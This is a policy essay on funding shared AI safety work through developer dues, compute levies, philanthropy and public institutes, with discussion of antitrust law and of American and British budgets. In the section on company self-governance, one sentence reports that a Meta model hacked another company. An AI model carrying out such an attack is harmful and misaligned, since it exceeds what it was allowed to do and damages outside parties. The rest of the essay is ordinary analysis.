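The companies haven't published a scale of dues or a budget. Based on Thomas's salary figure, a staff of 100 engineers would cost roughly $100 million a year, before any spending on computing power. If the three companies split that equally, each would pay about $33 million a year, compared with an average of at most about $2.5 million each for the AI Safety Fund's first $10 million. They could afford this, but it is harder to predict whether they would keep paying.

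Without government backing, industry funding is the only feature Thomas lists that the authority would keep. A developer could leave the Standards Authority whenever it wanted, whereas a brokerage firm can't leave FINRA because it dislikes a rule or a fee. Developers that never joined could still read the published standards. Dues would therefore be voluntary contributions to a shared good, as open to free-riding as any others.

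Members might each benefit enough to stay in the group. The White House Accord's six signatories have promised to hire external auditors by December 31, and a respected certificate for auditors would help them choose one and defend the choice. But the certifying authority may not exist by then. Signatories that have already hired an auditor will have less reason to pay for a certification scheme, particularly one that might reject that auditor.

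Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, instead of voluntary dues from developers. The levy would be a percentage of spending on computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. If that spending were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million. The levy would cover models run on American machines even if they were foreign or open-weight (meaning anyone can download their internal parameters). It would also reduce any one developer's influence over the budget, because no developer would pay the levy directly.

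The suppliers would pass the charge on to their customers, as Thomas expects. Developers would then pay indirectly, and so would businesses and university laboratories that rent the same machines. This fits Pigou's argument that a tax on pollution should raise the price of whatever causes it, but a university studying proteins would be paying for safety tests of other people's chatbots. Exempting small users would fix most of this, though it would add some paperwork. The levy still couldn't pay for work needed before governments act, because only a legislature can impose it.

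### Each company for itself

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, and he opposes having a private or public authority govern the whole industry. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he called excessive control by one entity AI's biggest risk in an August 2026 essay, and promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases met them. He also reportedly opposed the federal version of the standards body in a call with President Trump, although The Next Web cites another source who said he asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach.

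Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, takes a similar position. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he regards safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and that he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "not grounded on science".

If courts make each company pay for the damage its products do, each has a reason to invest in preventing it, and no committee has to agree on the method. Several companies trying different approaches may also find problems that one common test would miss. If a single authority set the test and chose a poor one, its mistake would affect everyone. The authority's founders would be the largest developers, so they could also write rules that suit their own products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer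 Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

The weakness of this position is that it leaves nobody to do the shared work. Meta's board can decide which tests Meta's models must pass, but that doesn't give regulators a way to compare Meta's model with Google's. Liability also works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets or nobody can trace its cause. And making a company responsible for its own product doesn't confine the damage to that company. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

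Zuckerberg and Huang may be less opposed to shared safety work than they sound. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House Accord, which committed them to regular meetings about common standards. They object to a central body with authority over them. A fund that pays for tests and lets each company decide how to use them would meet much of that objection, but it would not make either company contribute.

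### Joint funding and joint slowing under antitrust law

Companies that want to fund safety work jointly face the same legal risk that conditional pledges raised. American antitrust law restricts some kinds of cooperation far more than others, and the public argument in late 2026 often failed to distinguish between them.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement made for safety reasons can still be illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

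An agreement to slow AI development can look like a limit on output. Amodei called for coordinated pacing on September 12, 2026, and executives at competing developers endorsed it. Six days later, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs accept that AI may pose safety risks but allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to restrict competition, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

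Joint funding of research is different, provided each company still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to "jointly invest in safety research while independently determining our development timelines", which a court would view very differently. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also reduces the legal risk for research ventures, though they can still be sued. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and if they notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount.

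Officials have taken much the same view. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety coordination and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was more suspicious and said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports these remarks and treats joint testing and the exchange of information about threats as carrying less antitrust risk than discussions of release timing and training investment.

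In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowing. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a specific plan. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies were already revising their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

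Even favourable guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so company lawyers would still have reason to be cautious. But that is a poor excuse for not funding research. The AI Safety Fund has pooled competitors' money since 2023, and the September lawsuit is about an alleged agreement to slow down. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request for a narrow waiver to let developers coordinate on safety measures. Whatever the merits of that request, developers can pay for another virology test without waiting for an answer.

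Writing a test method together is fairly safe under antitrust law for the three founders of the Standards Authority. An understanding that none of them will release a model until it passes the test is riskier, because it affects when competing products reach the market. Hassabis's original proposal went further and would have let the body coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Without a statute or a supervising agency, the founders would have to defend any such arrangement themselves.

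Excluding competitors would add to the risk. If only members could see the tests or get certified, a company such as Cohere could argue that the authority existed to keep it out. Opening everything to non-members would answer that complaint but remove one of the best reasons to pay dues. The founders could instead publish the written standards for free and charge non-members a modest fee for certification, which would recover some of the cost without excluding competitors.

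They could also keep the research money in a separate fund, with its own administrator and no role in deciding when anyone releases a model. A court order against the authority's release rules would then be less likely to interrupt the work on tests. Meta, Nvidia, donors and governments could all contribute without accepting the authority's rules.

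## The case for philanthropy paying

A developer deciding alone stops paying for research once more of it would cost the developer more than it brings in. A donor that cares about the benefit to everyone will keep paying while the total benefit of further research exceeds the cost, for as long as its money lasts. The donor also has no product to launch and no legislature to persuade, so it can fund a test years before a company or regulator asks for one.

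Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, began working on AI safety years before Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in 2023. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists some of the shared groundwork it has supported. One grant went to Percy Liang at Stanford University for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and another supported LAB-Bench, a test of biology skills. Evaluators now run both tests on frontier models before release. Coefficient Giving also supports Epoch AI, which publishes data on the computing power behind AI models and on how fast they improve. The British government has cited Epoch's work, and companies often have little commercial reason to publish such data themselves.

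Small grants can be useful. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of comparable AI test results. The coalition, which has 400 members, had already built a common format for recording results. Without such a format, the same model can get different scores on the same test, with no record of the testing conditions to explain why. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the format.

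Donors chose to publicise these successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such grants fail. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects failure to be common. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation with the political theorist Rob Reich, he described "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1 percent of a portfolio's bets produce all of its value. A public agency would struggle to defend that failure rate to a legislature. But unless some funder accepts it, the untried audit methods and long-shot research that developers tend to neglect will not get funded.

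### Reich's argument for foundations and his objections to them

Reich's book *Just Giving* (2018) asks why a democracy should tolerate large foundations. His answer, summarised in Stanford Social Innovation Review, begins with a government that wants good results but doesn't know how to get them. It may not know, for example, whether universal preschool would improve education more than a better system of school finance. The only way to find out is to try several approaches, some of which have to fail. Voters punish officials, and investors punish companies, for spending money on failures.

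A foundation doesn't answer to voters or customers, so it can fund a risky idea and wait decades for the result. Reich calls this the discovery argument. He wants successful projects to "audition" for adoption by the state rather than stay with foundations forever, because governments have far more money and voters can remove the people who run them. Towns, for example, took over the full cost of Andrew Carnegie's libraries.

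Shared groundwork fits this argument well, since its purpose is to give a later law something to require. National AI safety institutes have already adopted Cybench, for example. But Reich's emphasis on patience matters less here. Illinois auditors will need working methods by January 2028, so a foundation's speed in approving grants is more useful to them than its patience. It is also possible that no government will take over a test, in which case the donor has to keep paying for updates or let the test go out of date.

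Reich worries about the same freedom that makes foundations useful. People who dislike a foundation's decisions can't vote its trustees out or take their business elsewhere, and organisations that hope for another grant seldom criticise the last one. American law requires private foundations to pay out 5 percent of their assets each year and file a basic tax form, but they don't have to explain their strategy or publish evaluations of their grants, and their founders can control them indefinitely.

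Taxpayers also cover part of the cost. In Reich's example from 2017, a $1,000 donation cost a donor in the top tax bracket $610, because the deduction saved $390 in tax. The federal government gave up more than $50 billion in revenue this way in 2016. When an American donor pays for a safety test, the public may therefore be paying for part of it without any say in which test it gets.

Reich proposes a minimum size for foundations, a limited lifespan (perhaps 100 years), and regular review of their strategies by outside experts. AI safety donors could adopt outside review without waiting for a law. Reich also doubts that most foundations take the risks his discovery argument requires, and cites several insiders who think they are timid. The argument is a standard for judging foundations, and he leaves open whether existing ones meet it.

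Berger thinks the standard is too narrow, and argued in the *Asterisk* conversation that philanthropy should also help people whom governments and markets neglect. The children who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections or pay drug companies enough to develop one. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, because a dangerous American model could harm people in countries that have no influence over American regulators. Reich accepted that his framework doesn't transfer easily to global problems, since there is no world government to adopt successful projects. But he rejected Berger's claim that giving is personal expression and needs little public justification. He said people may express themselves as they like, but that doesn't entitle them to tax subsidies and perpetual control.

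### How much the established donors spend

Coefficient Giving's main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger said that Coefficient Giving was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025. His other figures imply that the Gates Foundation spends roughly $8 billion a year, which would put Coefficient Giving at around $800 million. That covers all its causes, including global health, farm animals, housing and AI.

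Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy totaled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies that AI safety and security received $450 million to $750 million. Only part of that money pays for shared safety work. Coefficient Giving's own AI grants, for example, also support scholarships, policy research at think tanks, and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people.

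Several other donors choose their grants separately. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside the developers. Jaan Tallinn also contributed to that fund, and he supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from donors who would rather not select projects themselves. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF have also joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government.

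### Is an outside donor's dollar worth two to five?

Coefficient Giving wants more donors to fund AI safety. It says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones Good Ventures still considers worth making. If so, $1 million from a new donor can do as much good as another $2 million to $5 million from Good Ventures.

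The article gives four reasons for this estimate but no calculation. First, Good Ventures declines to fund some promising work, such as that of certain conservative policy groups, which leaves good opportunities for other donors. Second, many organisations, especially those working on policy, need varied funding to be credible. A group working on European policy, for instance, benefits from European donors. Third, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supply so much of the field's money that other donors can correct their blind spots. Fourth, the whole field is small relative to the risks.

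This last reason supports giving more money, but it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar would be worth more than one from Good Ventures. If the field is short of money, both dollars are valuable. The comparison with climate is similarly limited because it shows how much donors spend on each problem, but not how much each could use well.

Grantees' need for more than one funder could explain much of the multiple. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose each dollar does *v* times as much good at such an organisation as in Good Ventures' marginal grants. An outside dollar then brings the organisation $2, worth 2*v*, but takes $1 away from the marginal grants, so the net gain is 2*v* − 1. If *v* is 1.5, the outside dollar does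 as much good as $2 of marginal grants, and if *v* is 3, as much as $5.

The estimate is therefore plausible for a policy group that is turning money away. It is less convincing for a benchmark or a published alignment paper, whose usefulness depends less on whether the donor was conservative or European. Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the answer, since it advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and invites others who give at least $250,000 a year. A new donor should probably treat the multiple as an informed guess from an interested party.

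The best evidence for having more donors is that Coefficient Giving, by its own admission, was too slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It was still catching up in 2025. AISTOF had already been funding some of this work, and Coefficient Giving says it is glad of that. When one grantmaker dominates a field, its slowness to change its mind can hold back the whole field unless another funder has a different opinion and the money to act on it.

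### The OpenAI Foundation

A different kind of donor is now much richer than any of these. Its wealth consists of shares in the developers themselves.

A restructuring in October 2025 clarified the ownership stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. By the end of that year, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

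Its actual spending on safety has been much smaller, though it is growing fast:

| Period | All grants | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million paid | At least $1.95 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million paid | Very little, since $40.5 million went to community groups |
| About April to early December 2026 | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | More than $130 million in preparation for AI resilience, including work outside AI safety |

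The 2024 safety money was $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The AI Safety Fund grant could count as either developer money or philanthropy. The 2025 community grants went to 208 local nonprofits, and in October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 more, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). This money supports housing help, the arts and local journalism, among other things. The 2026 totals come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing *The New York Times*.

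Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, announced the $130 million in *Resilience in the age of AI* as a first set of grants covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He did not say how much would go to each, so the total is hard to interpret. Some of the biological work, such as better indoor air cleaning, could save lives without giving a developer or regulator any new way to examine a model.

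Model safety is much closer to shared groundwork. Bret Taylor, the foundation's chair, defined it in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* as independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million, or about 0.02 percent of the foundation's assets. That is more than three times what the AI Safety Fund had at its launch and would be a large increase for the field.

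The foundation had little time to make grants in 2025 after the restructuring, so that year is a poor guide to its future giving. Berger expects it eventually to become a private foundation subject to the 5 percent payout rule. On $167 billion, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. But the rule would not require any of that money to go to safety, and the foundation has made health one of its main priorities.

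### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline it has not yet disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. A month later, Anthropic's initial public offering valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar securities, as *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports. At those valuations, 5 percent would be worth $55 billion to $75 billion.

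Anthropic has not promised any of its public benefit fund to safety work. Its main example of a problem the fund might address is AI's effect on jobs, through donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic says it will keep its own safety research inside the business because that research has commercial as well as public value, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The October announcement included no timetable for payments or rules on who could receive them, and the plan still needed shareholders' approval.

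The fund is also less independent than a foundation normally is. It will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which could control the grants unless it adopts governance rules that prevent this. The fund's Anthropic shares will carry no votes while it holds them, as commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it couldn't use them to press Anthropic to release a test or host an evaluator. A grant from the fund would be closer to developer funding than to philanthropy, at least until Anthropic gives someone else control of the money.

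Anthropic's founders and employees could matter more than the fund. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that the founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth and that the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Together with the fund, these commitments cover roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares, so the personal pledges are about three times as large as the fund. These donors can choose causes without asking the company, and they may know better than most other donors which safety problems are neglected.

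How quickly the new money will arrive is very uncertain. Berger put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, and thought that spending 10 percent a year, or $40 billion, was "not a crazy assumption". Reich replied that even in earlier periods of public enthusiasm for giving, the wealthy tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. He worried in particular about donor-advised funds, investment accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit but don't require them to pay anything out by a set date. Berger's impression was that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, though Reich pointed out that individual accounts can still pay nothing for decades.

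### Few donors, little accountability and a stake in AI

Philanthropy for AI safety depends on a small group of people and organisations, and the new fortunes may expand that group less than their size suggests. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on diseases, came from Coefficient Giving. *Asterisk*, the magazine in which Reich and Berger debated the power of donors, also receives money from Coefficient Giving, though it says it keeps full editorial control. But Berger expects new donors to follow the advice of organisations like his well under half the time, so there should be more independent decisions than there are now.

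Relying on the new donors concentrates risk in another way, because their wealth depends on two companies. If investors lose confidence in AI, several large safety budgets could shrink at once. The donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and setting aside enough cash to fund a test for several years.

Foundations' weak accountability is less troubling when they fund shared safety work than in most philanthropy. Regulators and scientists can examine and reject a published test that a foundation paid for, whereas children in a school district that a foundation reorganises never chose the change. But regulators and scientists can't examine tests that the foundation declined to fund, and a regulator short of staff may adopt whatever test is available. It would help if foundations published their reasons for large grants and rejections.

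The National reports that Elon Musk, a competitor of Anthropic, suggested a more radical alternative to the Public Benefit Fund, giving the shares "directly to the public". That would take the decision away from Anthropic, but millions of small shareholders would have even less reason than four developers to pay for an audit manual.

The donors' investments are a more serious problem. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round. An investor who has promised the gains to charity won't become richer if the company succeeds, but will have more to give away. Such a donor can sincerely believe that the company's success is good for the world, and may therefore be slow to fund a test that would embarrass it or research that supports a costly mandate. Disclosing the shares would let others judge the risk. Selling them, or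 giving the money to a pooled fund that the donor doesn't control, would do more to reduce it.

The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the first of these, because selling too much of its stake could weaken its influence over OpenAI. But that influence may do more for safety than its grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University quoted by WTOP News, argues that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as how the nonprofit spends its wealth. The foundation's board is in charge of the company, so it could direct OpenAI to share its internal tests or give outside evaluators more access, which no other donor can do.

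## The case for public bodies paying first

Developers and donors fund shared safety work voluntarily and can stop at any time. A government can tax everyone, so nobody can leave others to pay. Taxation also raises the money from the people who benefit, many of whom have no other practical way to contribute. For example, a test that reveals that a model could help someone spread a virus protects many people who have never used an AI product.

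Taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose raising $1 in tax therefore costs the economy $1.25. In the earlier example, four equal developers spent $100 million in total when each decided alone, although $1.6 billion would have been best for the group. The cost of taxation would lower the best total to about $1 billion, which is still ten times what the developers would spend. A real government doesn't know the formula, so it could overspend or fund the wrong research.

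A government can also pay long before it can regulate. A law that requires safety tests has to specify which models it covers, what counts as passing, and what happens to a company that fails, and people can dispute each point. A grant to write the tests needs only a budget and a signed agreement. Britain has had a public institute for testing frontier models since 2023, but it still relies on voluntary commitments from developers. After an AI incident, the House of Commons science committee asked ministers whether those commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

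Different bodies can do the spending and the regulating. A research institute with no power to fine anyone can write a test that a regulator later requires. Companies also tend to accept public spending more readily than public rules. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a commentary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, reports that the industry wanted more money for Britain's institute in the autumn 2026 Budget. This support is self-interested, since companies don't have to pay for a test that taxpayers fund, but it makes the spending easier to pass than a mandate.

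### What Britain has spent

In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for the institute in the 2025 spending review, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In October 2026 her successor, John Healey, added £120 million to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

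These sums cover several years, and the October announcement gives no period for the extra money, so they don't show the institute's annual budget. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American testing body's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget (La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). That implies about $80 million, or £60 million, a year for the British institute. At that rate, the extra £120 million would cover two years. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

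The October announcement was part of a larger package for AI security, but most of the package pays for something other than shared groundwork:

| Recipient | Public money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million, including £100 million for a new lab | Detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments |
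| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding security weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI to defend against cyberattacks |

Only the institute's 29 percent share of the £415 million clearly pays for tests and standards that any developer or regulator could use. The other projects may be worth more to the public, since a faster vaccine could save many lives, but they protect people from attacks without providing new ways to examine a model.

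The package also does little for outside auditors. The government spends more on testing than any other, but its roadmap for building up third-party assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems, has no dedicated funding, according to techUK, one of the organisations helping to carry it out. Companies that offer assurance can now compete for money from a separate £80 million procurement scheme.

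### The Alignment Project

Britain also leads the largest fund in which governments, developers and donors jointly pay for safety research. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025 with more than £15 million. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, and venture capital for companies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, had raised the total to £27 million, or about $36 million.

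Applicants had six weeks to respond. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the whole £27 million goes to those projects, they will receive an average of £450,000 each. One group of economists, led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

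A developer has little reason to fund such long shots alone. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gives a similar reason for its grant, arguing that developers are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power but have no special advantage in many other kinds. Outside research is also a hedge in case the methods developers now favour stop working on more capable models.

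#### Who chooses the projects

The institute assigned experts as "research sponsors", who reviewed short proposals against five criteria, including feasibility and originality. Each shortlisted team then spent a few weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications. It excluded the sponsors so that they couldn't argue for their own teams. A selection board made the final decisions.

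The funders kept some influence over this process, because *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each of them "review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI joined late and says its money increased the number of vetted projects that could go ahead, without influencing the selection. A funder that joins after the experts have finished has less opportunity to steer the results, so this is a useful model for accepting company money. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

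The Alignment Project is therefore not strictly a pooled fund. Applicants go through one process, but different funders can offer them different terms. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme in general, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Grantees own what they produce, and the funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication. A company that receives venture capital may have commercial reasons to keep its results private, in which case they wouldn't be shared groundwork even though they came from a public programme.

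#### How much of the money is public

None of the project's announcements breaks down the £27 million by funder. OpenAI contributed about 21 percent, so governments supplied at most about 79 percent. If the total includes all £5 million of Amazon's credits, that maximum falls to 61 percent. The governments' actual share is probably lower still, because Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and other private backers also took part. The project shows that a public body can organise a fund and attract private money to it, but it is weaker evidence that taxpayers are willing to pay for alignment research.

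It also shows that a public promise can lapse. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute later posted a notice on the page for *The Alignment Project* saying that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. More than 700 teams had missed out in the first round, and the institute had told them they could revise their proposals and try again.

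### The American testing body

The United States has most of the leading developers but a much smaller public testing body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press calls it tiny and reports that it has lost staff.

Estimates of the Center's budget vary, perhaps because they cover different things. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year. NIST (2026) put the figure at $11 million in June and asked Congress for $28 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for the Center's work, which includes developing tests and standards and tracking what the most advanced models can do. Even $15 million is small for an agency that has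 to compete with developers' salaries and pay for computing power.

People in government and industry say the Center could use more money. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

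Agreement has not yet led to funding. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the Center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the bill raises the funding only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stops it from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. Even if the bill passes, Congress must separately appropriate the money.

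Transformer also warns that a budget as large as the British institute's might not give the Center enough authority to do its job. The Center examines American companies' models under voluntary agreements, so it can't insist on seeing one. That matters a great deal for policing a particular release, though less for writing a chemistry test or an audit manual, which takes expertise and money but no legal power.

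A government can use taxes to stop its own citizens and companies from free-riding, but it can't tax other governments. American developers and regulators can use methods that British taxpayers fund, so the United States has less reason to pay for its own while Britain keeps publishing them. Some governments contribute anyway. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes both back the Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute.

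### Are governments too slow to do this work?

Public bodies can fund AI safety research roughly as quickly as developers do. The Alignment Project, a public programme, announced its grants just under seven months after its launch, compared with six months for the first grants from the developers' AI Safety Fund. It also handled about eight times as many applications as that fund received in its second round. Public research funding is often criticised as slow, and one programme can't settle whether that is true in general.

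The grant terms were less convenient than the timetable. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a grantee has reported on its progress, so a small nonprofit needs enough cash to cover salaries until the money arrives. A foundation could pay in advance. Several applicants also asked how they could start within about two weeks of signing an agreement when they still had to recruit researchers. The institute replied that they could include recruitment in their project timetable or request a later start.

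Pay is a harder problem, though Britain has partly overcome it. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, under a structure that it says lets it "operate like a startup". Access to unreleased models and the chance to influence national policy probably make up for some of the lost salary. Britain's new biosecurity lab will go further, operating as an independent nonprofit that aims to move as fast as a private company. This freedom makes hiring easier but gives voters less control over what they pay for, which weakens one of the main reasons to prefer public money.

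### When the government changes its mind

The American record in 2026 is the best argument against relying on a public body alone. The Center's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also acting as the Center's director.

The Center also stopped publishing its findings. On June 26, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that the Center had been ordered to stop. The letter noted that this came soon after the June executive order that gave AI security work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Withholding findings can damage shared groundwork more than a budget cut, because taxpayers still pay for the research but other developers and regulators can't use it.

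According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center were informally reporting to a White House office in November. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and money. Both could be true, and if the Center gained funding but couldn't publish, its work would be useful only to the government.

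Some of the administration's allies also worry about political interference. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, urges Congress to increase the Center's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. Congress could do this by funding the Center for several years at a time and requiring it to publish its test methods unless a named official explains in writing why a method is too dangerous to release.

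British support for the AI Security Institute has been steadier, and it survived a change of chancellor. But Reeves and Healey belong to the same party, so that support has not yet been tested by a government that didn't want the institute. Private partners could keep some of the work going if a government withdrew its support. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI, in partnership with the American Center, published DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge whether models pose a risk in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The test was made public even though the Center had stopped releasing its own findings.

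### Credits and access from developers

Public bodies also depend on the companies whose models they study. In Britain, for example, the government is providing £100 million for a biosecurity lab that will also rely on company contributions. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government describes this as up to £300 million in backing, two-thirds of which the companies would provide in kind.

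That total probably exaggerates what the companies are giving up. If each developer spends £30 million to supply credits that customers would buy for £100 million, the two companies would together spend £60 million, and the lab's backing would cost its supporters £160 million rather than £300 million. The credits are also worth less to the lab than cash, because it can't use them to pay a biologist or buy a competitor's model. If it would have bought only £20 million of computing with its own money, most of the remaining credits may do little good.

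Access is different because a public body may be unable to buy it at any price. Developers restrict their most capable biological models, and the lab could do little with frontier AI if they refused it access. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Using several suppliers gives the lab some protection, as does its plan to seek philanthropic money. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed number of years would help more, especially if it gave the company no say over research topics or publication.

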